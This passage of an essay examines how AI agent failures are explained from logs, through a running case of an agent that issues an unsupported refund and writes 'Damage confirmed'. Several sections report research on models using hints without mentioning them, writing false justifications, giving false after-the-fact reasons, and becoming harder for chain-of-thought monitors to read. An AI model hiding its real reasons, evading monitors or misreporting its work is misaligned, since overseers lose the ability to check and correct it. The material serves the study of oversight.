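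The size of the difference also depends on what replaces the timeout. If the working search had found a photograph of a crushed box, the agent would have been right to pay, and the comparison would have measured something else. An account that reports an effect of 60 points should therefore describe both the timeout and the search result that replaced it. The reruns also don't measure the effect of the permission check, because it was missing from all 40. Requiring an employee's approval might have stopped all 16 refunds.

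### What has to stay the same

A comparison of this sort is reliable only if the original state is restored accurately, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that restoration can fail unnoticed. They took 24 saved states from a simulated test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the agent with a fixed program so that no language model added variation. They restored each state from saved copies with identical hashes and started every copy with the same random seed. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states, and at a failure rate of 20% they differed in 20.

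The saved copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. After the researchers saved and restored that position, every run matched the original. Before that, the restored runs had matched one another in all 24 states, even when they were wrong, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the fault. Checking the final score would not have revealed it either, because the score was the same throughout. A shop trying to reproduce a random timeout in its mail search could easily have the same problem.

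Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Researchers would report:

- continuations of the same agent from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in the respect the explanation names
- a control in which the history stays unedited, compared with the original run
- a "replay certificate", which is a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs
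- whether the claim needs an exact replay or only the same spread of outcomes, with repeated runs in the second case
- evidence that the check would have detected a difference if there had been one

A researcher could instead use a method that predicts the results of such reruns, provided someone has validated it against real reruns and reported its errors. This standard is a proposal from a short workshop paper by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who say neither of their own measurements meets it. They also had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a working state mid-run and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

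The standard separates what the agent reads from the state of the world. In the refund case, the shop could hide the timeout message from the agent or make the mail search work, which are different experiments. Editing only the text can produce an impossible situation. If the shop restored the run after line 5 and deleted the refund from the agent's history, the history would show no refund, but the payment provider's records would still show one.

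Rerunning the same agent also requires using the same model. Liao and Liang took failed runs by a small language model in a simulated household and looked for the single change that would help it most. The small model's success rate was 25 percentage points lower when they chose the change by having a larger model finish the runs than when they had the small model finish them. Twenty reruns with the larger model were no more useful for choosing the change than two with the small one. If a shop's supplier has since updated the model, the shop can't repeat the refund run with the original agent, and it may not know that the model has changed if its log doesn't record the version.

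Liao and Liang also tried a model that read the log and named the best change. On household failures where at least one change was known to help, using the model's choices scored 53 points lower than using reruns. The log didn't show what was inside the closed cupboards. When the researchers gave the model that information, its choices still scored 19 points lower, mostly because it changed the right thing at the wrong moment.

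### When nobody can rerun the agent

In practice, most people who need an explanation can't run experiments. Testing T events, with F possible edits to each event and N repeats of each edit, takes T × F × N reruns. With one edit per event and 20 repeats, that is 120 reruns for the six-line refund log and 1,180 for a programming session of 59 actions. Each rerun may involve many model calls. A company might do this after a serious accident but is unlikely to for an 80-euro refund.

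Randomness means the agent has to be rerun more times, but the method still works, as the refund example shows. Changes in the environment are harder to deal with. If the shop reran the agent on its live systems today, order 5512 would already have a refund. The customer may have written again, and the courier may have deleted its records. The shop therefore needs stored copies of everything the tools returned, but these cover only the calls the agent made in the original run. If the agent looks up the courier's photograph for the first time in the rerun, there is no stored result to return.

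This difficulty is greater for robots. Investigators can't repeat a hospital robot's collision with a nurse to see whether a slower speed would have prevented the injury. They can feed the recorded sensor data back into the robot's planning program, but once the program chooses a different path, the recorded camera images no longer match what the robot would see. A simulator can generate new images, but investigators then have to argue separately that the real corridor and nurse would have behaved as the simulated ones did.

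Code can also provide evidence of cause, without a rerun. If a robot's behaviour tree allows "rotate and try again" only after "compute a path" has failed, the code supports the claim that the failure led to the rotation. Likewise, if the payment function can send money only when called, the refund depended on that call. Conventional software has many such links. In the refund log, the evidence of cause is weakest between lines 3 and 4, where a language model produced the next text and no written rule connects the two lines.

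### Causal graphs built from logs

A graph of the events is a compromise between reading the log and rerunning everything. Each event becomes a node, and an arrow runs from one event to another if the first could have passed information to the second. For the refund log, the arrows rule out a few explanations, such as line 6 causing line 5. They don't rule out many more, because the model usually receives the whole conversation each time it runs. Lines 1, 2 and 3 were all available when the agent wrote line 4, so all three have arrows to it.

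AgentScope uses a language model to describe each node in the graph, recording the step's purpose, the action taken and any sign that information was missing. The model then checks the graph for ten kinds of failure. One check is whether an action fits the reasoning just before it. The refund log passes this check, because a refund is a sensible response to "The order arrived damaged". Another check is for conclusions that the agent reached without essential information, which should catch line 4. In the final stage, a model weighs the candidates and selects one. This procedure makes the diagnosis easier to inspect, but the selection is still a model's judgement about what mattered.

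Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, use a graph to decide which reruns are worth doing. Using a large set of traces, they removed one event at a time and replayed the rest of the trace to measure how much that event mattered. They then trained a small statistical model to predict those measurements from 13 features, such as an event's position in the graph, whether it wrote to the agent's memory and how uncertain the agent seemed. The model can rank the events in a new trace without any reruns.

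On types of trace absent from its training data, the model's first five choices included 93% of the events that the replays had marked as most important. A simple weighted sum of the same features included 73%. Choosing five events at random included 45% in the main comparison, which suggests that many traces offered few events to choose from. The difference between the model and the weighted sum was largest in traces of agents that ran code, where the weighted sum identified none of the important events and the model identified all of them.

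These figures measure how well the model predicts one kind of replay, in which an event is removed. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of edit could produce a different ranking. Removing the timeout from the refund log is also different from making the search work. Still, it seems sensible to use the ranking to choose which events to test when reruns are limited, and much safer than reporting the top-ranked event as the cause without testing it. An event that nobody logged, such as the missing permission check, will not appear in the ranking.

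### Feature attribution and trace diagnosis

Researchers developed methods to explain single predictions before agents became common. SHAP divides a prediction among the input's features, giving each a positive or negative share. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's predictions for slightly altered versions of one input. Both can show which words led a model to classify a job advertisement as one for an IT job.

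Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, asked whether such methods also explain agents. They began with job advertisements, where feature attribution was fairly stable when the text changed slightly. The ranking of important words stayed similar for a simple classifier (rank correlation 0.86) and less so for a neural network (0.61). They then collected runs by a customer-service agent on 50 airline tasks and by a web agent on 33 research tasks. GPT-5 judged from each trace whether the agent had broken any of six rules, for example by losing track of a booking's current state. It wasn't told whether the run had succeeded.

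On the airline tasks, the agent had lost track of the state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. It succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this fault and 73.5% of those without it. To compare the two approaches, the researchers reduced each run to six yes-or-no answers, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP, which ranked departures from the user's intent first and state tracking second. This ranking is useful for improving the agent in general, but it can't show a customer which step went wrong in one booking, whereas reading the trace can at least point to one.

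Chaduvula and colleagues state that the SHAP results show only correlation. Their trace diagnosis, which they present as the better method for individual failures, also shows only correlation. GPT-5 read the logs and flagged faults, but the researchers didn't correct any faults and rerun the agent. They also didn't compare the flags with human labels, so the study doesn't show how often GPT-5 identified the right fault. The samples are also small. The percentages for state tracking correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. The web agent succeeded only twice, which is too few for any comparison.

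An event can be more common in successful runs without causing the success. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool use in 45% of successful runs and 32% of failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the flag picks up minor, recoverable mistakes by agents attempting more complicated operations.

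## Why the agent acted as it did

Premise 4 is that the account gives the agent's reasons. An agent's reason for an action is a goal or a piece of information that it had when it acted and that its choice depended on. An overloaded mail server may have caused the refund for order 5512 by making the search time out, but the agent had no information about the server, so the overload can't have been its reason. This definition doesn't assume that an agent has thoughts like a person's or that its reasons are good.

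How much a log reveals about reasons depends mainly on how the agent chooses its actions.

### Agents that follow written rules

Suppose a hospital robot's planner scores each route by its length in metres, adds 30 points if the route is crowded, and takes the route with the lowest score. The direct route is 40 metres long and crowded, so it scores 70. The detour is 55 metres long and empty, so it scores 55, and the robot takes it. If the log contains the rule and the scores, a reader model only has to report that the robot took the longer route because the direct one was crowded. Without the extra 30 points, the direct route would have scored 40 and the robot would have taken it, so the choice did depend on the crowd. A behaviour tree also makes the reason for an action easy to report, because its branches link each action to a goal.

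In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used agents with hand-written rules in three simulated environments, so that a program could read off each agent's goal and put it into a sentence. They used these sentences as the correct explanations to compare others with.

Such an explanation gives the rule but not the reasons behind it, such as why an engineer chose 30 points instead of 10. If a neural network detected the crowd from camera images, the log shows why the planner chose the detour but not why the network detected a crowd.

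### A stand-in for a neural policy

A policy is the part of an agent that turns its current situation into its next action. When the policy is a neural network, it does this through many calculations on learned numbers, none of which is labelled as a goal or a rule. The log then contains only states and actions, such as where a robot was and which way it turned.

In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Guo and colleagues proposed explaining such an agent through a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates its behaviour. The method has three steps:

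1. Software trains a decision tree to choose the same actions as the agent. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there rubble in room (0, 4)?", in which every branch ends in an action.
2. For the action that needs explaining, the software extracts the questions and answers that led the tree to that action.
3. It turns this path into text and gives it to a language model, along with a description of the environment and some worked examples. The language model writes the explanation.

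The main test is a simulated rescue in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Suppose the engineer moves east although rubble is in view. If the decision path contains only questions about unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring before clearing the rubble.

A move often fits more than one strategy. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4 explained 20 ambiguous moves by agents that explored before they rescued anyone. It identified the strategy in 90% of cases when given the path, but in none when given a sample of the agent's past states and actions instead, because it assumed that an agent on a rescue mission would rescue people as soon as it found them. A reader model that infers reasons from a bare log could easily make the same kind of mistake and produce a wrong explanation that sounds sensible.

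The first version of the method trained the tree on recorded runs. The 2025 version also lets the tree act, records what the original agent would do in the states the tree reaches, and retrains the tree on those actions. This should improve the imitation, but it requires a working copy of the agent. An investigator with only an old log would have to use the first version.

### Whether people predicted the agent better

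The earliest user studies measured preference. In the first, 32 people preferred the tree-based explanations to sentences that a template had produced from the same paths. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports the second, in which 40 people gave 1,106 answers and also preferred the tree-based explanations to those based on samples of states and actions. Neither group preferred explanations by a human expert. These results concern how plausible the explanations were. About half of the sample-based ones contained invented facts or faulty reasoning, but this had no clear effect on people's choices.

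The 2025 study used a harder test, in which 29 university students watched an animation of an agent's moves, predicted the next move, then read an explanation and predicted again. Their predictions were significantly more accurate with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation, the template explanations or the sample-based ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the tree-based explanations and the expert's. The improvement over no explanation might come partly from having a second attempt, but the advantage over the other explanations can't, because participants also made a second prediction after reading those.

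The size of the benefit is less clear. Zhang and colleagues report odds ratios of about 4, 14 and 18 for the three comparisons (1 would mean no difference), but the main text and the appendix differ on which ratio belongs to which comparison. The tree-based explanations helped the students more than the sample-based ones, but the students showed no clear preference for them. In interviews, some accepted that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent it described, but liked it because it could have been true of another agent.

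### Right predictions from the wrong mechanism

A surrogate can predict an agent well and still be wrong about why it acts. The training looks for

surrogate = the tree that minimises the average of L(agent's action, tree's action)

where L is a penalty for choosing a different action from the agent. The formula contains nothing about how the agent reached its action, so two trees that make the same choices for different reasons get the same score.

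Suppose a hospital robot slows down whenever its camera detects a crowd. The surrogate's inputs include the time of day but not crowding, and it learns the rule "slow down during visiting hours". If visiting hours make up 40% of the data, and the robot meets a crowd 90% of the time during them and 5% of the time otherwise, the surrogate predicts correctly in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 93% of cases. A language model would then write that the robot slowed because it was visiting hours. A nurse could use that explanation to guess what the robot will do this afternoon, but the explanation would be false, because changing the clock would not affect the robot.

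Zhang and colleagues studied rescue agents that ignored rubble and victims and moved in a fixed pattern. GPT-4 explained the agents' moves and then predicted what they would do next.

| What GPT-4 received | Strategy identified | Next action predicted | Reason for next action identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the decision tree | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| Sample of states and actions | 5% | 65% | 0% |
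| No data on past behaviour | 0% | 35% | 0% |

GPT-4 could tell from the sample that the agents kept moving north and south, so it often predicted the next move, but it never identified why they did so. The path usually revealed the strategy but often contained too little information to predict the next move.

Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not represent the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be accurate enough for its purpose, just as people get by with rough ideas of what their pets want. This is a fair defence when the explanation is for someone who shares a corridor with a robot, but a much weaker one when an inquiry has to establish whether the robot detected a patient before it moved.

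### Hints that models used without mentioning them

Language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to avoid this problem. Researchers call this text a "chain of thought" and call it faithful if it reflects what influenced the model. This differs from an account's faithfulness to a log, since a reader model can quote line 4 of the refund log perfectly even if line 4 had nothing to do with the payment.

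In the best-known test, from 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint toward a particular answer, such as a note of what the user believed. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time, and often wrote false justifications instead.

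Young repeated the basic test on twelve models with published weights, in 41,832 runs. Depending on the model, the hint was acknowledged in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. Across all the models, the rate was 54% when the hint was a user's opinion. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, though answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short and may just omit the hint. Either way, a reader model that sees only final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

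Such rates depend on how researchers classify acknowledgements. Young had earlier applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A hint that suggests answer C might lead a model to recall and write down facts in favour of C, and those facts might then determine its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the related possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, so no single sentence would reveal it.

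The objection is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning as irrelevant to the answer, but it isn't enough to defend premise 4. If a hint determined which facts the model looked for, an account that lists those facts but not the hint omits the most important influence on the answer.

### Whether the text affects the action

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether agents act on the reasoning they write. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small file system in which an agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the agent's reasoning between the two histories in each pair.

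Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning. When that reasoning was replaced with the reasoning from the other history, in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, even though the correct history was still in its prompt. That is almost as often as it moved the file when it really was unlocked (45 cases). The newer Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly in this test. But swapping the reasoning had little effect on it when the file's lock had changed since the start, so that the agent had to work out whether the file was currently locked.

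This resembles the refund log, where line 4 contains the claim that the order arrived damaged but line 2 shows no damage report. An agent like Qwen3-8B could well act on line 4 and disregard line 2. However, when Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair. A shop that wants to test the influence of the agent's reasoning should therefore replace all the reasoning before the payment, because changing one sentence may not be enough. Both models are small and the task is artificial, so stronger agents may behave differently.

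Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, split the decisions of poker-playing agents into two steps and found that one of them, from the stated decision to the action, was very reliable. When the agents had to label their decision, their action contradicted the label in under 2% of cases. An earlier count of 22% to 26% came from software that misread phrases such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger".

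The step from the reasoning to the decision was less reliable. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning and noted that it needed only 16.7% to justify staying in. It then restated its rule, under which it should have raised, but only matched the bet. Of the 653 errors that Wang could classify, 218 were of this kind, and in 99.5% of those the agent chose the more cautious action. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate by about half. Such lapses made up only 8% of the classifiable errors by DeepSeek's reasoning model.

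In such a case, "The agent matched the bet because it was following its rule" would be false, even though the log contains both the rule and the decision. The agent also wrote that its hand was of "marginal strength", which is a better clue to its caution than the rule. A reader model should check that a stated reason leads to the action before joining them with "because".

### Less informative reasoning in newer models

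These experiments mostly used small or older models, and the newest evidence is discouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that an observer is less able to identify relevant facts about its behaviour, in this case from its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model's technical documentation calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

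These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to escape detection, so they show what it can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

The decline may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies monitorability indirectly, by measuring how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Better base models and some design changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can improve the second. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Competition could also make monitoring harder. Several safety experts told Fortune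 (2026) that a design feature of Astra might encourage other companies to go further, until people can no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

Training may reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding models for reasoning that carries more information about their final output. Monitorability improved in all three test models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. But reasoning can help a reader predict the output without including what drove the choice, just as a decision tree can predict a robot's actions without including what caused them.

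### Asking the agent afterwards

A manager who doubts the refund might ask the agent why it paid. The answer would be a different kind of evidence from line 4, which came before the payment and could have influenced it. An answer given the next day is new text that the model produces from whatever is still in its prompt. The prompt may not include the model's earlier reasoning. The standard software for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, for example, removes the reasoning from previous turns.

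Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested such answers in cases where they knew the true cause. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that normally included Albert Einstein more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave Einstein out. The stated motive was hatred of humans in one version and the misuse of his name by pseudo-scientific groups in another. Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

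| Model | Lists that still had the expected item (extreme motive) | Admitted the extreme motive | Admitted the mild motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 1% | 14% |

In the published example, the model said it had left Einstein out because he overshadows other scientists. That was false, because Einstein nearly always appeared in otherwise identical runs without the inserted sentence. The model may still have had access to the sentence, since in one of the rare admissions a model referred to the instruction in its private reasoning.

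The experiment is limited because the models hadn't produced the inserted reasoning themselves, and few real agents would act on a motive as strange as hating humans. It is also unclear whether the researchers questioned models that had kept Einstein in the list. Including those models would somewhat lower the rate at which the motive was reported. Even so, Qwen3-8B rarely reported the mild motive, though there was no obvious reason to hide it. An agent's own explanation can suggest what to test, but a confident answer adds very little evidence that the stated reason is the real one.

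### What written reasoning is good evidence for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring written reasoning is promising enough to use alongside other oversight methods, even though it misses some misbehaviour, as every other known method does. This is reasonable, as long as people use the written reasoning for the right questions.

Reasoning is most useful for what it contains. If the refund agent had written "No damage report, but I will say it was confirmed", that would be strong evidence that the agent had noticed the missing report before it paid. Reasoning can also reveal a misread tool result or a rule that doesn't support the decision. It is especially informative on tasks that a model can't do well without it. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file system, Qwen3-8B without reasoning broke the locking rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. With reasoning,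 the rate fell to about 2%, so writing out the reasoning clearly helped the model follow the rule.

Reasoning is much less useful for showing that something had no influence. Suppose there is a probability p that a hint influenced an answer, and that a model mentions a hint it has used with probability m and never mentions one it hasn't used. If the reasoning contains no mention of the hint, then

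P(hint used) = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + 1 − p)

If p is 30% and m is 25%, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probability falls only to 24%. If m is 90%, close to the rate for the best model in Young's test, it falls to 4%. The same silence can thus provide very little or quite a lot of information, depending on the model. Few people who read a log will know m.

Written reasoning can also mislead a reader model about what the agent did. Exame describes a simulation by the British AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, checked logs of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it had only the actions and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of logs or explain the result, and in other published tests the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. A sensible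 precaution would be to have one model check the tool calls before any model reads the agent's reasons for them.

### "Damage confirmed, refund issued"

The agent wrote line 6 of the refund log after calling the refund tool, so the line can't have influenced the payment. It implies that the agent paid because it had confirmed the damage, but it is closer to an after-the-fact explanation than to reasoning, even though nobody had asked for an explanation. A reader model might explain the refund in any of the following ways.

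| Statement in the account | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote that the order had arrived damaged, then called the refund tool | Lines 4 and 5 support it |
| The agent paid because it had concluded that the order was damaged | Line 4 makes it plausible, but only reruns could test it |
| The agent reached that conclusion by confirming the damage | Lines 2 and 3 show no confirmation |
| The agent paid because the mail search had failed | Neither line 4 nor line 6 mentions the failed search |

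The last statement could still be partly right, because the timeout made unsupported refunds much more common in the invented reruns. The timeout may be like a hint that changes a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

Several reasons would produce the same six lines. The agent may have misread "if it arrived damaged" as a report of damage, followed an instruction in its system prompt to trust customers on small claims, or treated a search with no result as permission to go ahead. The shop could test for a misreading by rerunning the agent with the request reworded as "Find out whether order 5512 arrived damaged, and refund it only if it did." If the unsupported refunds became much rarer, the wording of the request would be a better explanation than anything the agent wrote.

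## Whether readers catch a wrong explanation

Premise 5 is that people who rely on the account can find its errors. Checking an account means comparing it with evidence that its writer did not produce. The shop's manager checks the account of order 5512 by opening the order record and the result of the mail search. Asking the reader model whether it is sure isn't checking, because that model wrote the account. A developer usually has the access and training to check, a manager may have only the access, and the customer has neither.

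An explanation saves a checker no time if they have to reread the whole log. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives some idea of how long that rereading takes. Two researchers went through 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps a person would need to trace or verify the answer. This took about 20 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per run, although the average run had only 12 steps. About three of the 12 steps were needed. A checker who could go straight to those three would avoid most of the work, but would have to trust the person or system that selected them.

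### A valid pointer to a false claim

Suppose the reader model writes, "The agent confirmed that the parcel had arrived damaged (line 6)." The table shows four tests of this claim, from least to most demanding.

| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The line exists | Does the log have a line 6? | Pass |
| The quotation matches | Does line 6 contain "Damage confirmed"? | Pass |
| The line supports the claim | If line 6 is true, is the claim true? | Pass |
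| Independent evidence supports the claim | Does any line that the agent didn't write show damage? | Fail |

Ordinary software can apply the first two tests almost instantly. *Insights Generator* (2026), which describes a tool for finding patterns across many traces, requires its model to give a trace identifier and a word-for-word quotation for each piece of evidence. A program can then catch invented lines and misquotations, but it can't check whether the model understood what it quoted. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude annotated 96 agent runs. None of its records failed the automatic checks of format and vocabulary, but Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them.

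The third test needs a person or a language model, because a claim and its evidence rarely use the same words. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues describe graphs that record whether each piece of evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or fails to support it. Checking claims this way would catch "The agent searched the customer's mail successfully (line 3)", since line 3 records a timeout. It would miss the claim about damage, because "Damage confirmed" plainly implies it, so the person or model must also check who wrote that line.

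People make the same mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a participant who used a web agent to order food. The log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser had gained only two.

None of the four tests finds omissions, such as a timeout left out of the account, because each test starts from a claim in the account. Software could help by listing every error and timeout in the log that is missing from the account. A log also contains text written by the agent and by outsiders, which can influence the reader model.

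### Asking the same model again

Another simple check is to generate the account several times and keep only the claims that recur. This works well against random errors but not against consistent ones. If a model has a 10% chance of inventing a particular detail in each draft, three independent drafts will all contain it 0.1% of the time. But if the model misreads "Refund order 5512 if it arrived damaged" as a report of damage 90% of the time, all three drafts will contain the error 73% of the time.

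Ganesh and Shokri (2026) write in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that techniques that compare a model's samples "detect consistency, not correctness". *DECK* (2026) calls an error "entrenched" if the model repeats it in every sample and assigns a high probability to its words. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) finds that confidently repeated errors form a distinct group, and that agreement between samples is less useful for detecting them than for detecting other errors.

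According to *DECK*, the hardest case is when a model gives the same confident answer every time to a question that no model could answer. Many questions about agents are like this. The refund log doesn't show why the agent wrote line 4, so if ten drafts all give the same reason, their agreement is evidence only about the reader model.

### A second model from another developer

A second model is a better checker if it reads the log itself, but it may misread the same lines. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often model judges make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two answers. They convert a group of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

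effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Three judges count as three independent judges if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. On one dataset, ρ was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Each was right about 92% of the time, and a majority vote raised this only to 93%.

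The same figures give an estimate of how many errors a second judge would catch. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.64% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong in about 4.8% of cases (0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92), so the second judge would miss about 60% of the first one's errors.

Choosing a judge from a different developer may help less than people expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more of their errors. But among the newer and stronger models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation between errors was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among Google's own models. Large models shared far fewer errors with small open ones (a correlation of 0.07), but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time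 and would raise many false alarms. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one grading model's confident errors.

Judging answers is a different task from checking an explanation against a log, and the correlation could be lower when both models have the log. A team can find out only by measuring it on explanations whose errors are already known.

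### Errors planted on purpose

One way to get such accounts is to add errors to correct ones. The shop could change "The mail search timed out" to "The mail search found a photograph of a crushed box", mix the altered accounts with unaltered ones, and count how many altered accounts the checker catches and how many unaltered ones it wrongly flags. This method works whether the checker is software, a model or a person.

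A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a manager catches errors. If a manager catches all 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, because a manager with that rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20).

The result also depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed 75% of these errors in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

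To make their planted errors harder to spot, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, told a model to write "plausible but incorrect answers" and then edited these to match the correct ones in format and detail. Such errors are probably closer to the ones a reader model makes than a photograph that obviously doesn't exist.

### People checking agents

Researchers studied overreliance on machines long before language models. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the concern to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". Bainbridge observed that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the machines but takes away the experience they need to step in when the machines fail.

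Their own experiment suggests that the problem is serious for agents. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others. Presumably some of the extra time went on fixing the error, so these figures don't show that looking for longer would have been enough.

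Better displays save time but have so far done little to improve accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with twelve technology workers each, using an agent called Magentic-UI. In the first, the agent had to compare the price of an annual aquarium pass with daily tickets. For six participants, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only three of them noticed.

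The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished runs. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they had a text that linked to screenshots, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is uncertain. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

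For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements to the full trace. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the plain trace. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, which isn't a meaningful difference in such a small study. When participants missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. The list may have contributed to this higher confidence, because it showed a green tick whenever the trace recorded a requirement as met, even if the agent hadn't met it. For order 5512, the list would have shown a tick beside "Confirm the damage".

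HANSEL, a display that Zhang and colleagues built for web agents, shows the pages the agent relied on, with the agent's searches and filters still in place, and lets the user continue from there. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted a correct one 67.9% of the time with HANSEL and 60.7% of the time with the agent's response, links and trace. That difference could easily be due to chance. They were clearly faster with HANSEL and much more confident (6.05 out of 7, compared with 4.82).

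### Explanations and passages

The best evidence on model-written explanations comes from Irons and colleagues. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages most relevant to the answer, and the third had a language model's explanation of the answer. The last two rows of the table do not appear in the study but follow approximately from its averages. If w is the share of wrong answers, then

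wrong answers caught = 1/2 + (accuracy − share accepted) / 2w

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

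People with the explanation were almost twice as fast, but they missed more than half of the errors and were just as confident in their judgements as the others. The three groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but most of the answers were right, so a group that accepted nearly everything still scored well.

The model was told to justify each answer, which makes this a hard test. Sometimes it explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. A reader model told to point out what the log leaves open might do less harm. The effect was also concentrated in answers that summarised or combined several facts, as most accounts of agent runs do.

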